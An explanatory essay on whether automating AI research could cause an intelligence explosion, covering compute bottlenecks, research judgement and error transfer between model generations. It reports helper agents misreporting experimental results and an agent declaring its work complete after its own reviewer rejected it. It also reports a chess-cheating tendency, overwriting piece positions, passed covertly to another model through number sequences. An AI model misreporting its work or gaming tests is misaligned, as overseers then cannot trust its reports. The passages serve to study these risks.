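According to the compute objection, if a company adds AI researchers much faster than chips, many of them will have to wait to run experiments. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and every test uses chips. A biology department would have the same problem if it hired a hundred more researchers without building more laboratories, because many of them would have to wait for a bench.

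Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. If the workforce grew a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much.

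The objection depends on three claims: AI research can't advance without experiments, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of useful experiments, and more or better thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Its critics mostly accept the first claim and dispute the other two.

### How much computing power goes to experiments

AI companies already spend far more on finding out what works than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. Press reports put the research figure at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread that cost over several years, and Epoch AI doubled it on the assumption that the period was two years. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it used the rental price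 of chips and assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of them ran for 90 to 165 days. For the other models, it estimated how many calculations the training took and what that much computing would cost.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, training data generation, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often between short runs and after failed ones.

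A company that already knew which ideas would work could skip the tests and pay only for the final runs. Going by its 2024 figures, OpenAI might have produced the same models for about a tenth of the cost if it had known this in advance. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to save money by copying what had worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

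Two newer figures are larger, but neither separates experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025. Anthropic published some of its costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share sale. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier.

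AI companies keep adding computing power. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The compute objection concerns a case in which the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the computing power available to them.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if having more of one is of little use without more of the other, like taxis and drivers. They are substitutes if one can largely replace the other, like gas and electric heating. Economists often describe the range between these extremes with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. A simple one for AI research is:

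research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both starting at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ% more chips per researcher. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The formula assumes that σ stays constant as the mix of inputs changes.

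Suppose AI increases research labour 100-fold while experimental compute stays fixed. With a low elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the result is:

research effort = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98

This is the same as Amdahl's law when half of the work becomes 100 times faster. With a high elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, and the result is:

research effort = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25

The same increase in labour therefore doubles research effort in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. The table shows what happens as labour keeps growing.

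| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can increase effort only up to a ceiling, and progress near that ceiling slows as new ideas become harder to find. More chips raise the ceiling. If the company in the first calculation also tripled its experimental compute, effort would rise 5.8-fold instead of twofold.

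### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research from how companies responded to prices. If chips halve in price relative to researchers and σ is 2, a company will use four times as many chips per researcher, and compute will take a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as many, and compute's share will fall.

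They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research in those years, which is reasonable for most of the period.

One version of the analysis measured compute as raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, making compute and labour strong substitutes. With equal weights in the formula above, 100 times the labour would then raise research effort about 35-fold.

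The other version used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate for σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A negative value is impossible in this model, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

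The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside its final training runs as on them. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor for every company and year, the estimates of σ don't change, but they could change a great deal if the ratio varied over time. The assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes, although this is one of the inputs whose effect Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

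The first estimate is also less reliable than it looks because it relies on chip rental prices, which don't reflect how better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality. After an online discussion of an early version, Whitfill and Wu re-estimated σ, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months. This lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10).

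That result turns compute and labour from substitutes into complements, but only barely. With the estimate of 0.89, the ceiling in the formula is about 270 times the starting level, so it would hardly matter at first. The ceiling falls to less than five times the starting level if the estimate is two standard errors lower, and disappears if it is two standard errors higher.

Later work has not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether it does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour,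 but leaves a full account of its role to future research.

### How better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The A-Lab still had the same four furnaces after it made a new compound. But if an AI researcher finds a way to train models with half as much computing power, the company can train twice as many test models on the same chips, which eases the shortage that was limiting its experiments.

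*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson, gives one of the main replies to the objection that computing power for experiments will limit AI research. Davidson accepts that AI researchers need experiments but denies that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of them.

The difference can be large even when labour and experiments are strong complements. With σ at 0.5, 100 times the labour only doubled research effort. If training also becomes 10 times more efficient, K should count experiments rather than chips, and it rises from 1 to 10:

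research effort = 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/100) = 18.2

If better algorithms increase labour and experiments by the same factor, research effort rises by that factor too, whatever σ is. Progress could then sustain itself without more chips if the extra effort outweighed the rising difficulty of research.

However, the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments a company can run may not grow equally fast. AI researchers depend mainly on inference, while many experiments consist mainly of training, and an improvement to one doesn't always help the other. If inference became 100 times more efficient and training only twice as efficient, a company with a σ of 0.5 would get less than four times the research effort, because it would again have far more researchers than experiments to give them.

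### Findings that appear only near the frontier

Cheaper experiments help only if researchers can still learn what they need from them. The money OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, excluding final training runs, could have paid for about nine copies of those runs, about 900 tests at 1% of their size, or about 9,000 at 0.1%.

Suppose algorithms then become twice as efficient, and the company uses the gain to train a model with twice as much effective compute. A test at 1% of the new model's scale also needs twice as much effective compute, so the company can still run only 900 of them. For this reason, better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments in Whitfill and Wu's model. The company could delay training a more powerful model and use the gain to run more tests, but it would then have to wait longer for better AI researchers.

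Some evidence suggests that tests on small models miss a lot. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate yearly gains in pretraining efficiency of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, these gains compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold, respectively. Measured in doublings, small models would have shown less than half of the frontier progress.

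But researchers don't need to see the whole gain in a small model if they can see how it changes with size. If a new architecture saves 5% of the compute in one model, 10% in a model ten times larger and 20% in one a hundred times larger, they have good reason to try it on an even larger model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could improve extrapolation. If researchers could learn as much from models a tenth of the size, they could run about ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. However, a trend can fail to hold at larger sizes, and researchers have to do a large run to find out.

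Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments. Davidson also argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter. But the number of researchers and the total supply of chips both grew over the same period, which may have hidden a slowdown. Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data whether this happened, because they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

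### How low the ceiling might be

Davidson also thinks better reasoning can replace many experiments, though probably not without limit. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that factories are often short of one input even when they have plenty of another. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power were the same in AI research, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only five or six times faster on today's chips.

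Forethought's note gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide:

- The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, but automated AI research could increase the ratio of labour to chips by a factor of thousands or more.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.
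- AI researchers have many ways to save compute that a washing machine factory lacks. They can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient.
- Over longer periods, producers find ways of working that use an abundant input better. This may take people decades, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.
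- Some routes to better AI, such as better scaffolds, don't need large experiments, and progress could continue if only one of these routes remained open.

The point about manufacturing data is convincing, but if those data are a poor guide, that makes the ceiling less certain and doesn't show that it is high. The survey shows that researchers think talent matters a great deal, but it rests on only eight guesses. The hope that a single route will be enough has less support, because the gains from editing scaffolds seem to run out until a better model arrives.

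Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2, progress could become at most 32 times faster. With 100 times the labour, research effort would rise about 6-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 10-fold if it is 0, a small difference. With 100,000 times the labour, it would rise about 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. He therefore expects a shortage of compute to matter mostly in the later stages of a software intelligence explosion.

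He very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. AI research could speed up a great deal without reaching that extreme. His range for ρ depends heavily on his view that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Someone who thinks a maximum of 5 is realistic could accept most of his other arguments and still expect a bottleneck much sooner.

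### Lambert's case for falling returns

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, also expects AI systems to become central to AI research, and he predicts at least a year of rapid progress. But in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks "loss and repetition" increase as companies put more agents and compute into a problem.

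Lambert's objection differs from the compute objection. In the formula for research effort, a company that doubles both its researchers and its experimental compute doubles its effort. Lambert disputes this. He accepts that better AI will speed up parts of the work, but denies that the loop can keep running without losing efficiency. If he is right, the loop would lose efficiency even if the company bought enough chips for every agent.

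Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will try about 10 different ideas, 100 agents will try about 63, and 1,000 agents will try nearly all 100, so the last 900 agents add only about 37 ideas. Agents could avoid duplicating work by sharing a list of what others have tried, but they would still have only 100 ideas to try.

Lambert is more concerned that automated research is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and agents would need a very different skill to improve many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.

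Agents that discover more useful changes could increase the demand for experiments, because the changes might interfere with each other. If agents find 20 changes, there are 190 pairs that might interfere. With 40 changes, there are 780. Researchers wouldn't test every pair separately, but the work of combining discoveries could grow faster than the number of discoveries.

Lambert bases his case on examples and experience rather than a measured rate of loss. Karpathy's results count somewhat against Lambert's case, since the gains from the agent's 20 changes added up and carried over to a larger model. But that model had only one main score to improve, so the result doesn't show that agents can balance the many demands on a frontier model. Falling returns don't by themselves rule out acceleration. The models of self-sustaining progress already assume that researchers working in parallel repeat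 some of each other's work, and the outcome depends on how much effort is lost that way.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill showed in a 2025 essay that compute can matter a great deal even if it imposes no ceiling. They assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 1, and estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Research effort then rises with the cube root of labour, so 100 times the labour raises effort only 4.6-fold if the supply of experiments is fixed. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Allowing for compute divides these by three, to between 0.4 and about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden had lowered their own estimate by only about a quarter to account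 for the effect of fixed compute on experiments.

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data will add little, and they propose new experiments. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. The budgets would need to differ a lot. With the simple formula, halving compute cuts research effort to 67% if σ is 0.5 and to 73% if σ is 2, a difference that would be easy to miss among researchers of varying talent. Cutting compute to a tenth reduces effort to 18% and 43% respectively.

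They also suggest training models of several sizes with old and new algorithms to see how well gains in small models carry over to larger ones. Other experiments would vary the training data and the algorithms separately to find out how much of what counts as software progress comes from better data.

The largest of these tests would be very expensive, because checking whether a result holds at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. The companies' own records would be a cheaper source of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how much they spend on experimental compute in each area of research and how this changes over time. These figures would replace the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

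## How researchers can tell whether a change is an improvement

Cheaper experiments speed up AI research only if their results show which changes to keep. The feedback loops in the earlier sections all depend on a measure of improvement, such as a kernel's running time or a self-rewriting agent's score on coding tasks. If the measure is poor, the loop keeps harmful changes along with helpful ones.

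Suppose that agents propose 100 changes to a training method. Ten of them help and 90 do harm, each by the same amount. A test that passes 90% of the helpful changes and 10% of the harmful ones will pass nine of each, so the method gets no better. Adding agents to propose 1,000 changes in the same proportions wouldn't help, because developers would then keep 90 of each. But if they improve the test so that it passes only 2% of the harmful changes, they keep nine good changes and about two bad ones from the original 100, and the method improves.

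### Fast and slow signals

AI researchers can get some very good signals quickly. A computer can time a program or run its tests within seconds, and anyone who repeats the measurement should get much the same answer. Other signals take far longer, and people may disagree about what they mean. The waiting times in this table are rough estimates.

| Signal | Typical wait | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
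| Running time | Seconds to minutes | Whether the program matters much to the whole system |
| Passing tests | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
| Training loss, or how badly a model predicts its training data | Minutes for a small model, weeks for a large one | Whether the model is more useful |
| Usefulness to the people who work with it | Weeks to months | Effects of other changes made at the same time |
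| Behaviour in deployment | Weeks to months after release | Rare failures |
| Value of a research direction | Months to years | What a different direction would have produced |

A good result on a fast signal may not carry over to a slow one. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a METR trial in which programmers took longer to finish their work with AI tools, although people had expected the tools to save time.

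Scientists usually judge research through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. This process is slow, and its decisions depend partly on who reviews the paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

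AI systems have produced papers that passed peer review, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one being accepted.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues, led by a group at Princeton University, therefore devised a more demanding test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote it to review the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

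They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, credits for renting chips, and access to the web. It worked in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw and could start other agents, including one that reviewed its drafts using the conference's form. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. The team stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day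 deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts.

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Detecting lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents had done the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' searches of earlier research impressed the reviewers, who found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers look better. Helper agents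 misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The agents did much worse when their first ideas failed. The one studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after weak tests that relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

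The agents also received useful criticism and failed to act on it. The AI reviewer they ran themselves never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the human reviewers later found. But it listed the serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

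Neither agent ran out of money. They spent $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its work again. Both agents knew about the conference's nine-page limit, but their papers exceeded it.

The team repeated the question about lost accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold was to blame. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and started a larger test of one only when little remained. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was an improvement on the Claude runs, but it made no new contribution and also reported a negative result.

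### What two rejections can establish

An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. By the usual 95% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The records of what the agents did are more informative than the number of failures, because the same faults appeared in both projects and with both models. The records show that these agents can do weeks of engineering and still choose poor experiments, but they don't show how often this happens.

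The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, and they had far less time and computing power than the original authors. But more time or computing power might not have helped much, since the Claude agents left much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and reasoning.

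虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, includes the objection that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems. The objection seems right for faults such as ignoring the page limit, which software could easily enforce, but it is less clear how a scaffold would make an agent recognise a promising idea. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

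The team plans to test more papers and newer models, but no new results seem to have appeared by November 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answered "No", based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a separate test by Epoch AI.

A much larger experiment ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a site for sharing research papers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models, so agents could check a result by rerunning the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

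Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
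| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may reward thoroughness more than human specialists would, and the differences in novelty and significance are small. The organisers also noticed that the agents often chose familiar topics or slight variations on existing tests, and people still had to work out which results deserved attention.

Even the agents' rigour may depend on the setting. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) covers a separate study that found integrity problems in 84% of 135 AI-generated papers. According to the article, this shows the limits of checking only the finished manuscript. Reviewers on alphaXiv could also run the code.

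### Narrow and broad capability

If AI improves fastest where results are easy to check, research could accelerate while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues study this by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which the rest of the economy uses. Because only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, this feedback loop can become self-sustaining without much improvement in broad capability.

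Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on its pass-through, which is the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The condition is:

total elasticity + change in pass-through > 1

The total elasticity is the same as in the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, except that the feedback loop now includes only narrow capability. The change in pass-through is the percentage by which pass-through changes when efficiency rises by 1%. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less outside AI research.

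Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15% faster. If each doubling also cuts pass-through by 20%, the growth rate of broad capability is multiplied by 1.15 × 0.8, or 0.92. In the formula, the change in pass-through is about −0.32, which brings the sum down to 0.88. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while progress in broad capability slowed.

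Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but other skills were short of data. They admit that this division is too neat, because much of mathematics and coding is also easy to check and would probably accelerate. Progress on such tasks could eventually spill over into others.

It is unclear how much the loop of AI research improving its own researchers depends on research judgement. If most progress at AI companies comes from improving fixed scores, as Anthropic's account of scaling things up and fixing what breaks suggests, the loop may need little judgement, and the shadow evaluations may test something inessential. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. But if the loop does need judgement, weak judgement will slow AI research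 itself as well as its applications.

The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* warns that AI agents without good judgement could still advance capabilities by trying many ideas against measurable targets. Safety researchers often can't do this, because they have to decide whether a model is safe before its release and can't release it repeatedly to count the harm. AI systems could therefore become more powerful faster than researchers learn to make them safe.

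### Training material for skills that are hard to check

Models can generate their own training material where software can check the answers, as in mathematics. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* examines whether the lack of such checks in other fields would hold back self-improving AI.

Davidson expects AI researchers to get around the problem by finding a learning algorithm that needs much less data. He argues that this must be possible because people learn from little data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed far more practice. An AI system that learned this efficiently could pick up many skills from digital environments and might need only a small sample of human work to confirm that those skills carried over. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects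 the market to find a solution.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, thinks a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion. AI research includes skills such as designing experiments and coordinating many projects at once, and much of what people know about these has never been written down. Companies could record experts at work, but Reed expects this to take months and the first attempt to fail. He expects such delays to add several years to the process.

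Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. He says human expertise is already a severe bottleneck. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre sells the product he describes as hard to make, but he also has direct experience of the shortage.

Davidson's point about human learning shows that far less data can be enough, but people also learn from teachers and from years of seeing how their decisions turn out. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples of good research decisions, though it would still need a way to tell which decisions were good.

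### Whether models can learn research judgement

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. As evidence, it reports that later models did better on its test of suggested next steps. Another Claude model judged that test, so it is useful to compare the results with human preferences as well.

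*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

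Claude Fable 5 chose that proposal 60% of the time, just above what chance would explain. The other 18 models did no better than chance. If all 19 were guessing independently, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one would score this well. But Fable 5's score rose when it did more reasoning, from 48% to 60% on this test and from 46% to 58% on a harder version, so its result may not be luck.

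Before the discussions, the researchers' own judgements were a poor standard, since they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about which techniques would work and weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model trained to match these preferences might therefore learn the experts' mistakes too.

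The LessWrong post on safety research compares models' suggestions with what researchers actually did, which avoids asking for opinions. The test involved hiding the follow-up experiments in four safety papers and having models suggest up to 64 experiments for each. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of the seven from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more powerful Fable 5 on all four papers, which is slight evidence against the idea that judgement improves automatically as models become more capable. The evidence is weak because the test used only four papers and an AI judge. It also gave no credit for good suggestions that the original researchers hadn't thought of.

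Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of using a reliable AI reviewer to train judgement through reinforcement learning, because the reviewers in their experiments found many real faults. However, both papers reviewed deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. A reviewer used for training would also have to recognise good research, or the model might learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving its work.

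A company could also train a model on the outcomes of its own experiments. The model would predict which of two changes works better, and the company would run both to check. Small experiments could quickly produce thousands of such results. From them the model would learn to choose among changes whose effects show up soon, which is valuable but doesn't include choosing a whole research programme.

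### Late answers in AI research and the natural sciences

Scientists in other fields also have to act before they know whether they are right. Drug developers may not learn until Phase II trials that they targeted the wrong protein, and chemists argued for more than two years about what the A-Lab had made in 17 days.

AI researchers face some of this delay too, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a model that does well on benchmarks may disappoint its users. But they can often get an answer sooner than a biologist could. They can rerun another team's code, as the agents on alphaXiv did, and shorten a large training run in ways that aren't possible with a clinical trial.

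AI research has less of an advantage in judging whether a direction was worth pursuing. That depends on what other researchers later build on it and what they might have found by working on something else, and rerunning the original code can't show either.

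## Errors passed on to the next generation of AI researchers

When the A-Lab's software misread its X-ray patterns, the mistake didn't make the chemists who later checked the results any worse at reading patterns. AI researchers don't have this protection, because if developers train a flaw into a model and then use that model to check their next results, the flaw may impair the model's ability to find it.

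Experiments have shown several ways for a flaw to pass from one model to the next. Some are much easier to notice than others.

### Loss of variety

Suppose one training example in 1,000 shows an unusual way of solving a problem. Even if a model learns the examples perfectly and writes 1,000 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the unusual method. If none does, a successor trained only on the new examples can't learn it. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which rare cases disappeared as models trained repeatedly on model output, and what the models learned drifted towards a poor imitation of the original data. Researchers call this model collapse.

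Whether errors build up as models train on earlier models' output depends heavily on whether the original data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories to help train the next, which started from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting text they had not seen, and by the eighth generation one of them was producing made-up words. Later models did at least as well as the first when the new stories were added to the old ones instead.

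They also worked out why, using much simpler linear models. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the error from the first. If the data accumulate, the nth generation adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total error never exceeds 1.65 times the error from the first generation.

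Keeping the original data may not always be enough. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error in image models still rose slowly and that generated faces lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted when real and synthetic data were mixed, and another which argues that accumulating data only delays it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the share of real data must stay high enough, which could become harder as models write more of the training material.

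AI companies also usually filter what their models write, unlike in these experiments. A filter can remove wrong answers, but it can't bring back a method that the model no longer tries. Still, this is the easiest of these faults to detect, because developers can test each new model on the original data.

### Traits in unrelated data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. It worked when both models came from the same base model, but not, for example, when they fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4.1.

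A likely reason is that two copies of a model have the same hidden links between, say, owls and certain patterns of numbers. Training one copy to imitate the other's numbers changes some of the weights that also affect what it says about owls. A different model has different links, so the same numbers should have little or no effect on its preferences.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could pass on a tendency to cheat through number sequences. They had models play chess against a program so strong that a model could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared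 with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on an unaltered teacher's numbers cheated in at most 7.3%.

Later work suggests that the shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small models that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison model, and the median increase in those cases.

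| What teacher and student share | Share of runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

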